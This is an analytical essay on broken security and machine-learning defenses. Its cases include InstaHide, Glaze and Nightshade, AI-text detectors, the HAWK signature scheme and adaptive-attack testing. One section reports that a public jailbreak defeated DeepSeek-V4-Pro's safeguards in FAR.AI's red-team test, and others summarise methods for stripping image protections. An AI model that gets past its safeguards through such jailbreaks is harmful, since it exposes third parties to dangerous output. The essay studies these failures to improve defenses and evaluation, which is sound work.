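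InstaHide's authors said that the method was still secure in some settings, that the attack wasn't yet cost-effective in the settings they had in mind, and that they had never meant the method to be as strong as the encryption used for critical systems. Carlini replied that the original paper contained no such limit. A university news article, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy and deep learning* (Schultz, 2020), appeared seven weeks after the team received the draft and didn't mention the attack. In it, Zhao Song, one of InstaHide's authors, said that "a secure system is not something that you can break or not break", and that what matters is how quickly someone can break it and with what results.

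Song's point is sound, but designers who want credit for slowing attackers down have to state how much protection they offer. The InstaHide paper called the method private without defining privacy, so no experiment could contradict the claim. Carlini's team had to propose several definitions and show that InstaHide failed each one. The challenge helped because it set a clear goal. Without it, InstaHide's designers could have said that the attackers had broken something they never promised.

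The InstaHide challenge page lists the successful attacks. It describes the attack on the random number generator as exploiting a bug that is "not fundamental" to the scheme, which is fair, since a better generator would fix it. That argument doesn't apply to the main attack.

InstaHide also shows how researchers can cite a break and keep building on the broken method. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) discussed Carlini's attack in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* but still called InstaHide "state-of-the-art". They found that data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, easily defeated that attack, and then they broke the augmented version with a new attack. If they had stopped after the first experiment, readers might have concluded that InstaHide was safe again.

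Another team specified how much an attacker could change an image only after its defense was broken. NeurIPS 2018 selected AmI, a face recognition defense, as a "spotlight", an honor for the top 3% of submissions. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini fooled it every time with attacks that did not take the defense into account. The AmI paper had no threat model. Its authors told him they had meant each pixel to change by no more than 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. The attack also worked within that limit, which ended the dispute. Carlini thanked the team for releasing its code, which had made the test possible.

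### Who can correct the record?

Unlike academic journals, the largest machine learning conferences generally can't print corrections or force retractions, according to *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). These conferences have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no procedure for attaching a correction. Authors may withdraw a paper voluntarily, but they rarely do, even after admitting a mistake. ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but few people see them and no independent expert checks them.

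This description covers machine learning conferences, and S&P is a security conference. Still, the S&P chairs couldn't or didn't get Carlini the code he needed, and he ended up publishing a blog post, as Schaeffer and colleagues say critics usually do. A post is quick, but it isn't peer reviewed, and its influence depends partly on how well known the critic is. Carlini has a large audience, but a student who found the same bug might have received no reply.

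Even a published critique may reach few readers. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique of a prominent paper on adversarial examples that has 2% as many citations as the original. But researchers who cited only the original may still have known about the critique, or may have cited the original for a point the critique doesn't address.

Critics also make mistakes. In 2024 a team that included Carlini and Florian Tramèr, the lead author of the 2020 re-test, announced a break of "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that combines a model's judgments of an image at several resolutions. A bug in their code allowed changes ten times larger than the defense's limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that some changes were up to 20 times too large, reaching 160 steps on the brightness scale of 255. Changes that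 large can turn any image into a grey square, which would defeat any defense, so the attack's success is not evidence that this defense is weak.

The critics corrected the bug and disclosed it on the first page of the new version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). Within the proper limit, their attack still cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. According to the note on the errors, the defense keeps some robustness against properly limited attacks, which is compatible with these results. Most papers that proposed a defense later broken have no comparable notice on their first page.

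### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a separate track for papers that challenge earlier work. It would cover results that others can't reproduce, and reproducible results that rest on a bad assumption or don't support the paper's conclusion. Researchers could also submit critiques of their own papers. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes, so readers of the original could find it.

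Critiques can already appear in the main program, and some have won awards. But Schaeffer and colleagues say that reviewers are often indifferent to critiques of work they don't know, and occasionally have ties to the people being criticized. In their proposed track, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it addresses a central claim, and how influential the criticized paper has been. The original authors would take part in the review. The track might have to give up anonymous review, because evidence such as a public exchange about buggy code would identify the critic.

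Their model is the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created because its usual criteria didn't suit that kind of work. They wrote an example submission about a paper that ICLR had chosen for an oral presentation in 2025. They reanalyzed the paper's evidence, ran further experiments with its code, and concluded that the evidence didn't support the central claim.

They concede that the track could attract nitpicking, personal attacks or coordinated campaigns against highly cited authors. They also accept that some refutations would be wrong, citing the bug in the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere". To address these risks, they propose strict review, possibly with several rounds of discussion between critics and the original authors.

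A defense's authors are well placed to spot an attack that exceeds the stated limit, but they can also stall. In the case of Sabre, Carlini waited six weeks for code. The track would need a deadline after which reviewers judge the critique against whatever the authors have released. Favoring critiques of influential papers could also leave little room for breaks of the many obscure defenses that no outsider has tested.

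NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, but no major machine learning conference appears to have adopted it as written. The closest thing is a new track for reproducibility papers at NeurIPS 2026, which grew out of a challenge that researchers first ran in 2018. In its announcement, *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS states that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

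The new track is narrower than the proposal. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment. A paper must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it doesn't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The call includes no promise of a link from the criticized paper to the new one, and no formal role for the criticized paper's authors.

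A critique of Sabre wouldn't qualify, because submissions have to concern papers published in leading machine learning conferences and journals since 2025. The emphasis on reproducibility also doesn't suit broken defenses well, because someone who reran a buggy evaluation might get exactly the numbers in the paper. They would have to build a better attack to discover that the defense doesn't work.

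Such an attack might fit better in the NeurIPS track on evaluations and datasets, which now invites negative results and critical analyses. Software engineering is further along, as its conferences have had tracks for replications and negative results for some time. The *Call for Papers* for ISSRE, a conference on software reliability, announces one for 2026. Authors there can also submit their own failed attempts at a problem they later solved.

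## Why do some broken defenses stay in use?

Most people who rely on a defense never read the paper behind it, so a refutation linked to that paper wouldn't reach them. Sabre's failure matters mainly to researchers, but other defenses have thousands or millions of users. Many of these users keep using a defense after someone breaks it, for different reasons. Artists who alter their images to hinder AI training have few alternatives and can't easily check whether the alteration works. People who use DeepSeek's models lose little when the safeguards fail, because most of the harm would fall on others. Schools that run essays through AI detectors can point to newer products that are much more accurate than the ones that failed.

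### Glaze and Nightshade

Someone who wants to copy an artist's style can fine-tune an image generator (train it a little further) on a few of the artist's pictures. The generator can then draw almost anything in that style. Glaze, a free program that a University of Chicago lab released in March 2023, is supposed to prevent this. Before posting a picture, the artist runs it through Glaze, which makes small changes to the pixels that people barely notice. Image generators convert each picture into a compact set of numbers before learning from it. Glaze chooses changes that push those numbers toward another style, which makes the altered picture an adversarial example used for defense. A model trained on altered versions of realistic charcoal portraits might then produce something closer to a Jackson Pollock painting.

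The same lab released Nightshade in early 2024 to deter companies from collecting art in bulk without permission. After Nightshade alters a picture of a cat, a person still sees a cat, but to an AI model the picture might look like a chair. A model trained on enough of these pictures will draw a chair when asked for a cat. By March 2025, people had downloaded Glaze more than 5 million times and Nightshade more than 2 million times, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025).

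Glaze's website tells artists that nobody can undo the protection simply by taking a screenshot, resizing the picture, compressing it or adding noise. It also says that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future technique could expose art they have already protected.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). The researchers assumed that a forger could get only protected pictures, which favors the artist, since most artists also have older, unprotected work online.

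The team chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work was unlikely to appear much in the original training data of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a freely available image generator. For each artist, they fine-tuned the generator on 18 protected pictures, then generated pictures from ten prompts. They did this for each of the three protection tools, once without trying to remove the protection and once with each of four methods of weakening it, which gave 15 combinations.

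Paid online workers then compared each picture with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five workers judged each pair for quality, and five judged which picture better matched the artist's style. The measure was:

Success rate = comparisons in which workers preferred the picture made from protected art ÷ all comparisons

A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked almost perfectly.

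The most effective method had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It used only standard image-processing software that predated the tools. It worked about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%), although Glaze's makers had argued that an earlier attack was much less effective on artists the model didn't already know.

Even when nobody tried to remove it, Glaze did worse than its makers had reported. Workers preferred the picture made from protected art over the one made from unprotected art 30% of the time. In the makers' study, copying succeeded in 6% of cases with Glaze and failed in 4% of cases without it. Workers should prefer the picture made from protected art only in those cases, so at most 10% of the time. Hönig and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the fine-tuning software, and artists can't control which software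 a forger uses. Hönig and colleagues used a common public script, while the makers used a slightly different one.

One of the study's results looks stronger than it is. When the team kept the best of the four methods for each picture, the copies made from protected art always beat those made from unprotected art. But the team used the workers' own ratings to choose the best method. If four methods each had an independent 50% chance of winning a comparison, at least one would win 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, of the time. A forger can try several methods and keep the best result, but someone copying unprotected art could also make four pictures and choose one, which the comparison didn't allow for.

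The workers also weren't artists, who might notice differences that other people miss. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. They argue that ordinary viewers are relevant judges because these viewers are the customers an artist could lose. That argument is reasonable if the concern is lost sales, but an artist may also object to copies that don't fool anyone.

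### The makers' reply and the later attacks

Hönig and colleagues told the defenses' makers about the attack before publishing. Glaze's team thanked the researchers in a public note and confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, which had come out after the user study. The team released version 2.1 with changes to resist the attack.

Glaze's makers also argued that removing the protection damages the picture. The cleaning software replaces part of the original with an estimate, so a forger loses some of the style too. In their tests, faces, textured art and high-contrast art suffered the most damage, while smooth, flat-colored styles were more vulnerable to copying. They illustrated this with sample pictures but no user study. Some of the damage may have come from their own version of the attack, which they used in their first tests. The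 original code produced better pictures when Hönig's team sent it to them.

A year later, in *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognize the changes the protection tools make to pictures and remove them. They could do this because anyone can download the tools and make as many protected pictures as they like to train on. The model identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the untreated ones.

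That figure measures how well LightShed detects Nightshade, not how well it removes Nightshade or Glaze. A company that skipped every flagged picture would be doing what many artists want, but Nightshade could no longer damage its models, a threat that was meant to discourage unauthorized collection. A company that can also remove Nightshade's changes has no reason to skip any pictures. The researchers report that LightShed removes these changes effectively, and they also tested it on Glaze.

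Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, according to LightShed's website. The LightShed researchers share their code only on request and for research. In a University of Cambridge news release, Foerster said that creative workers need to know they are still at risk.

By February 2026, a forger didn't need a specialized tool to attack image protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used ordinary image-editing models to remove or weaken all six protection schemes they tested, including watermarks and defenses against deepfakes. They also redesigned two of the schemes to resist this attack, but it still beat both.

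The evidence on style copying is narrower. Pleimling and colleagues tested Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade. In one experiment with 19 protected Van Gogh paintings, an automated classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the pictures generated from the protected paintings. That rose to 74.6% after an image-editing model had cleaned the paintings. But Van Gogh was the top guess for only 4.1%, so by this measure the copies were somewhat recognizable and far from convincing. Van Gogh is also one of the artists whose styles Glaze's makers say it can't protect well, because generators have already learned them.

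In another experiment, 15 people compared generated pictures of cats. They rated pictures made after LightShed had treated the training images as clearly worse than pictures made from unprotected images. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. However, the participants found no significant difference between pictures made from unprotected images and pictures made from uncleaned Mist-protected images. With only about 20 pairs for each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Because it didn't detect any effect from Mist, it can't show whether LightShed removed Mist. The lower ratings may instead be due to LightShed damaging the images.

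Artists have kept using the tools. Glaze's website still offered the program in September 2026, as version 2.2, which added support for newer graphics cards. In July 2026 the site listed two known attacks on Glaze, the 2024 attack and an earlier one, but not LightShed, which had come out about a year before. News coverage hasn't always helped. Nine months after Hönig and colleagues published their results, Chicago magazine wrote that Glaze "ensures the output looks completely different from the artist's style."

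Download counts can't show how many artists downloaded the tool, because one person may download every update, and they can't show how many understood the risk. Some artists probably never heard about the attacks. Others may have known and decided that using a weak tool had little downside. Posting nothing would protect their art better, but artists need to be visible to find work. One expert told Fast Company Middle East that staying offline isn't practical because "that's basically people's livelihoods."

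### Does imperfect protection beat none?

Glaze's makers interpret the 2024 study to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and they disagree. They point out that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are also imperfect, yet people are better off with them. When someone breaks Glaze, the lab will update it, and artists will reapply it to their pictures.

Carlini replies that nobody can update a picture that someone else has already downloaded. A forger can save an artist's protected pictures today, wait for an attack on that version of Glaze, and then train a model on them. Carlini therefore published the attack as early as he could, which is his general rule for flaws that nobody can patch. The argument became personal, and the professor who criticized him on a public chat server in 2024 was Ben Zhao, who leads the Glaze project.

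The comparison with virus scanners is weak on this point. Updating a virus scanner protects the same computer that was at risk the day before, but updating Glaze protects only new pictures and any old ones the artist replaces. Copies in web archives and private collections keep the old protection. According to Glaze's own website, a future technique could expose art that is already online.

Even so, protection that eventually fails can be worth having. It may stop forgers who don't know how to remove it, and it may delay the others until a court or legislature acts, which is what the makers say they hope for. Hönig and colleagues' objection is that a false sense of security could lead artists to post work they would otherwise have kept back. Whether a tool does more good than harm depends on both effects:

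Protection reduces copying if (1 − d) × k < 1

Here d is the share of would-be forgers whom the tool stops, and k is the factor by which forgery attempts increase because the artist posts more work. If a tool stops 80% of forgers but its users attract twice as many attempts, copying falls to 0.2 × 2, or 40% of what it would have been. If the tool stops only 20% and attempts rise by half, copying increases to 0.8 × 1.5, or 120%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for Glaze.

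The 2024 study doesn't give a value for d because it shows what a forger can do, not how many forgers bother to do it. Researchers could estimate d by finding style-copying models shared online that imitate artists known to use Glaze, then checking how good the copies are and whether the models' makers removed the protection. To estimate k, they could randomly assign artists to see either the test results or only Glaze's own description, then compare what the two groups post over the following months.

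The value of d also changes over time. For a picture posted in 2023, it can only fall, because the picture stays the same while better cleaning tools spread. Re-testing old protected pictures every year would show how long a delay artists get. Existing evidence suggests the delay may be short, since the best cleaning method in 2024 relied on software older than Glaze, and by 2026 general-purpose image editors could clean pictures protected by other tools about as well. An outside test of Glaze's current version, with working artists among the judges, would show whether the updates have improved its protection.

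An average result might still mislead an individual artist. Hönig and colleagues found that protection varied greatly between artists, and that the tools gave artists no way to find out how vulnerable they were. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, propose a remedy. They applied six protection methods, not including Glaze, to 300 artworks at nine strengths, then trained models to copy the results. The same method at the same strength protected some artworks far better than others, and the differences were larger than those between repeated training runs on one artwork.

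Their program, PATINA, predicts how well each method will protect a particular artwork and recommends the weakest one that should be enough. It also warns the artist when nothing is likely to be enough. They set the threshold for enough protection at the point where about half of the copies no longer showed the style or were too distorted to use. By one measure of style, 17.8% of artworks fell short of that threshold when all of them got the same method at the same strength, compared with 3.8% with PATINA under the same limit on how visible the changes could be.

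The warnings aren't fully reliable. By the same measure, protection fell short in 12.8% of the cases in which the program predicted it would be adequate. These results also assume that the forger doesn't try to remove the protection. When Kang and colleagues added strong cleaning, no method protected many of the artworks. The warnings are still a practical answer to the complaint about false security, because an artist who gets an accurate one could post a smaller or cropped version, or keep the picture offline.

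On present evidence, Carlini is right that updates can't protect pictures that other people have already downloaded, and Glaze's makers may be right that it stops some casual copying. Carlini's argument about when to publish an attack holds even if artists are better off using Glaze than using nothing. But early publication protects artists only if they hear about it and change what they post. A prominent list on the Glaze website of every known attack, with measured success rates against each version, would do more to make that happen than another paper.

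### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

A jailbreak published on social media for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 model also worked, unchanged, on its later V4-Pro model. Anyone can download V4-Pro or use it through DeepSeek's servers. The jailbreak was one of three that defeated V4-Pro in FAR.AI's test, published in May 2026, and it had a 100% success rate in every area tested. According to *Security Stress Test*, using it took about 15 minutes of effort, and the jailbroken model remained nearly as capable as before in biology, chemistry and coding.

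The report omits the number of requests behind these percentages, so 100% is not a guarantee. But the main finding hardly depends on the sample size, because a company that tested a new model against well-known public jailbreaks before release should have caught this one. Either DeepSeek didn't run that test, or it knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

DeepSeek doesn't appear to have replied publicly or announced a fix. FAR.AI tested the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could add a filter for all its users at once. An unannounced fix there would be hard to detect without repeating the test. DeepSeek can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave out the company's filters.

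Better defenses already exist. After testing models from four other companies in July, FAR.AI concluded that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which some developer already had a working defense (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI has an interest in urging companies to invest more in safeguards, but two of those models withstood its attacks, which supports the claim that such investment works. However, many of these defenses run on a company's servers, so they would protect DeepSeek's hosted service far better than its downloadable files.

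Nothing suggests that customers left because of the report. Stanford added a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, to its service in October (*AI Playground & AI API Gateway Release Notes*, 2026). This is a different model from the one in the report, and the notes don't discuss its safeguards. Stanford may have had good reasons to offer it, since a researcher using it to analyze data isn't harmed when a stranger gets it to discuss weapons.

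Artists use Glaze to protect themselves and would suffer if it failed, whereas V4-Pro's safeguards exist largely to protect people who have never used the model. Customers gain nothing from stronger safeguards and may be annoyed by extra refusals, so a published failure creates little commercial pressure for a fix. Pressure would have to come from regulators, large buyers who set minimum standards, or the developer itself.

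### Detectors of AI-written text

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a model wrote a passage. Teachers use them to catch students who hand in a chatbot's work. A detector can fail by missing AI-written text or by flagging a person's own writing as AI-written.

OpenAI released a free detector of AI-written text in January 2023 and disclosed that it was unreliable. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a teacher ran it on 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, it would flag about five of the AI essays and about seven of the 80 human-written ones, so more than half of the accused students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July, citing its low accuracy. Because the detector was free, the company lost no revenue by withdrawing it.

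Workado had more to lose because it sold its detector. It advertised 98% accuracy, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that independent testing had found 53% on general text, little better than chance, and that the underlying model had been trained mainly on academic writing. Workado settled. The FTC's order, proposed in April 2025 and finalized in August, bars the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers. Workado may still sell a detector under the order, which doesn't apply to other sellers.

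Early independent studies also found that AI-text detectors performed poorly. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 14 tools in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, and none reached 80% accuracy. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays AI-written, though they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words.

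Some newer detectors do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI-written counterparts. The best detector came from Pangram Labs, which also flagged the AI-generated conference reviews mentioned earlier. On medium and long passages, it almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It also held up well against software that rewrites AI text to sound human. Only this detector could wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 human-written passages and still catch most AI text.

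"AI detectors don't work" was therefore a fair summary in 2023 and is too broad now. But a good test result applies only to the detector tested, which may not be the one a school uses. New language models and rewriting tools can also make a test out of date.

Even a low error rate can lead to many false accusations when a school checks every paper. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University turned off the AI-writing detector made by Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checks. Turnitin claimed that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written papers. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that about 750 could have been falsely accused. Turnitin responds to such concerns by saying that a score should start a conversation with the student and shouldn't be treated as proof of misconduct.

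Many schools kept using AI-writing detectors. In a national survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used one during the 2024–25 school year. Teachers needed some way to deal with students submitting AI-written work, and they had few easy substitutes for detectors, since oral exams and supervised writing take up class time.

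Teachers also seldom learn that a detector has made a mistake. An honest student who is flagged will deny cheating, but a guilty one might too, and when the detector misses an AI-written essay, the teacher grades it and never finds out. A teacher could therefore use a bad detector for years without seeing clear evidence against it. Schools could test a detector on essays written by hand in supervised exams, or on papers from before 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot. Since every flag would be a known error, the school could calculate a false-positive rate for its own students, including those still learning English.

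### Why HAWK's designers withdrew it in a day

HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or software update comes from its stated sender. Its designers had entered it in a US government process to choose signature standards that would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Anthropic published the attack on July 28, 2026, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

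Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. If a scheme falls from 128 bits to 64, an attacker needs about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, which is roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. That may still take a lot of computing. But candidates for the standard had to meet a stated level of security, so an attack that takes a scheme well below that level shows that the scheme has failed, even if nobody has forged a real signature.

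Neither Glaze nor AI detectors have an agreed threshold for failure. Glaze's makers and critics could disagree about whether the same 40% success rate meant the tool was still worth using. Detector sellers can choose which texts they report accuracy on. DeepSeek never promised that V4-Pro would resist any particular share of jailbreaks, so a 100% jailbreak success rate didn't contradict any published claim about the model.

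HAWK's designers had also submitted their work to a process meant to find flaws. Cryptographers publish full specifications, and rival teams and outsiders attack them for years before anyone adopts the winner. Several candidates usually drop out, so withdrawing one is normal. Glaze's makers keep its source code private to make attacks harder, so Hönig and colleagues had to test the finished program without seeing its code. Secrecy may slow some forgers, but it also means outsiders start looking for flaws only after artists have begun to rely on the tool.

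The biggest difference is probably that nobody was using HAWK. Its designers could withdraw it without leaving customers unprotected, recalling a product or losing sales. If the attack had appeared five years later, with HAWK built into phones, browsers and payment systems, the designers could still have admitted the failure within a day, but replacing HAWK would have taken years. In the meantime, many people would have kept using a defense they knew was broken.

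## Do adaptive-attack requirements work?

AI defenses seldom face the years of outside scrutiny that cryptographic candidates like HAWK go through before adoption. Researchers have instead tried to get authors to attack their own defenses before publishing them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest instructions for doing so.

### What the guidelines ask

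An author who follows the guidelines states a threat model and assumes, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, that the attacker knows how the defense works. The author then has to try as hard as possible to break the defense. Running existing attacks at their default settings isn't enough, because their designers tuned them against older defenses.

Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures.

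The effort authors put into attacking their own defense should match what they claim for it. For example, authors who say that a spam filter will stop spammers who can't see its code need to imitate those spammers, while those who claim that a self-driving car's vision system is robust in the worst case have to imagine an attacker with unlimited time.

The guidelines also include sanity checks, which show whether the attack itself is working:

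- An attack that takes many steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step.
- Allowing larger changes to an image should raise the success rate, until the model is only guessing.
- An attack that uses the gradient should do better than one that doesn't.
- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference. If it helps a lot, the attack stopped too early.

Finally, authors should release their code and the trained model. Without them, outsiders have to rebuild the defense, and in the 2018 re-test this took five times as long as attacking it.

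Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, didn't satisfy them all. A conference that used the checklist as a pass-or-fail test would probably reject some good papers and accept some bad ones.

### Authors as attackers

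Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. All thirteen defenses they re-tested failed, even though ten came from teams that had tried to break their own work, by Carlini's count.

This is the closest thing to a natural test of the guidelines, but at least one of the defenses was published before them, the guidelines were voluntary, and there was no comparison group of similar defenses. Still, all ten defenses failed, which suggests that an author's own adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness.

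Some of the defenses had been tested carefully. One used a separate detector for each type of object to check the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues thought its authors "seemed to have done everything right" and expected it to withstand their attacks. But the original test tried to fool all the detectors for wrong answers at once, when an attacker needs to fool only one. Because an attacker can change an image only slightly, trying to fool them all wasted much of the permitted change. Aiming at one wrong answer at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% for another.

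Another defense, The Odds Are Odd, detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the model's scores change. Its authors adapted their attack to the noise, but the attack still pushed the model toward an unusually confident wrong answer, which the defense could detect. They reported catching 71% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues made the scores resemble those of an ordinary image, and the defense caught none of their adversarial examples.

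In two other cases, the paper's own results contained a warning. ME-Net tried two adaptive attacks, and both did worse than a standard one. Under the 2019 checklist, authors should verify that their adaptive attacks do better than any others. Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which proposed a detector, ran two versions of an attack that normally give similar results, but one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other 32%. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to a missing operation in the attack code.

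They also suspect that authors copy attacks that beat earlier defenses without adapting them enough. Papers that break defenses usually present only the attack that worked, so readers don't learn how to develop such an attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described their whole process for attacking each defense, including ideas that didn't work.

Even with better instructions, authors have an incentive to stop testing early, because an author who breaks their own defense may have nothing to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new idea for an attack has an independent 30% chance of exposing a bad defense. An author who tries two ideas will miss 0.7², or 49%, of bad defenses, while an outsider who tries ten will miss 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If 5 out of every 100 proposed defenses are robust, as in the earlier example, about 10% of those that pass the author's test will be robust,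 compared with 65% of those that pass the outsider's. Both testers could truthfully say that they had used adaptive attacks, so a rule that requires only an adaptive attack would not distinguish between their tests.

### Standard attack suites

One alternative is to take the choice of attack away from the authors. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program that runs four attacks on an image classifier and has no settings for the user to choose.

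Two of the attacks follow the gradient but choose their own step size. They start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and return to the best image found so far. One of the two also deals with overconfident models. The usual attack follows a gradient that shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the correct label. If the model is so certain that the computer rounds its probability to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack gets stuck. A designer can cause this by accident, because multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 makes it more confident without changing any of its answers. AutoAttack gets around the problem by trying to increase a ratio:

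(score of the best wrong label − score of the correct label) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct label scores 9 and the next two score 6 and 3, the ratio is −3 ÷ 6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio at −0.5, so the attack can continue. The ratio becomes positive when the model outputs a wrong label.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 models. Some of the poor tests in those papers had been attempts to follow the 2019 guidelines. But roughly three-quarters of the models stayed within 10 points of their reported accuracy, a much better result than the thirteen defenses had in the other 2020 re-test.

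*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for image classifiers, with AutoAttack as its standard test. The organizers run the test themselves and also show the lowest accuracy that anyone else's attack has produced. When a program flags results that look unreliable, the organizers try adaptive attacks. An earlier site, RobustML, relied on outsiders to submit attacks, but too few did.

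The RobustBench leaderboard has produced some credible evidence of progress. One model listed in 2021 kept 66.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 66.56% under its authors' own, slightly stronger test. By comparison, the adversarially trained network that survived the 2018 re-test kept 47%, though against different attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench had 186 adversarially trained models on its four main lists. The newest CIFAR-10 models dated from 2024, perhaps because many researchers had moved on to language models.

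RobustBench is reliable partly because it leaves out the defenses that are hardest to test. It excludes classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, that make random choices, or that solve an optimization problem for each image. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they know of no standard attack that works well on all such defenses. Such defenses misled many of the researchers whose work was re-tested in 2018 and 2020.

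AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses in defenses it is able to test. It had been run on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested. It only partly succeeded against two of the four, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. "Ensemble everything everywhere" also did well against AutoAttack before Zhang and colleagues ran the adaptive attack described earlier.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. A fixed suite of attacks can therefore expose a weak defense, but passing the suite doesn't show that a defense is strong. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, and the results support that use.

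### Contests and bounties

Open contests bring in attackers who have no stake in the defense. In the contest Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025, the participants as a group beat more scenarios than an automated search did. But a contest tests only the defenses available before its deadline, a criticism Croce and colleagues make of two robustness contests held at NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018.

In FAR.AI's tests of commercial chatbots, an experienced tester did far better than a program that combined jailbreak techniques at random. But Timm and colleagues found that both did best against the same models in the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A simple automated test may therefore identify the weakest safeguards while greatly understating how easily an expert can defeat them. However, the results agree partly because the tester and the program used the same set of techniques.

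Paid bounties give outsiders a reason to keep attacking after a defense's author would have stopped. But bounty results are hard to use as evidence because companies often require the confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize. For example, Anthropic's announcement of a clean result for Claude Fable 5 doesn't show how often bounties uncover failures.

### AI systems as attackers

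AI agents could make adaptive testing much less work. In the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code for image-classifier defenses and asked them to break it. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. One agent broke 75% of the defenses written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research. An agent with a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defenses. Anyone choosing between the two agents by their exercise results alone would therefore have picked the one that broke fewer research defenses.

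Those results date from March 2025 and almost certainly understate what current models can do, as the Anthropic model's attack on HAWK suggests.

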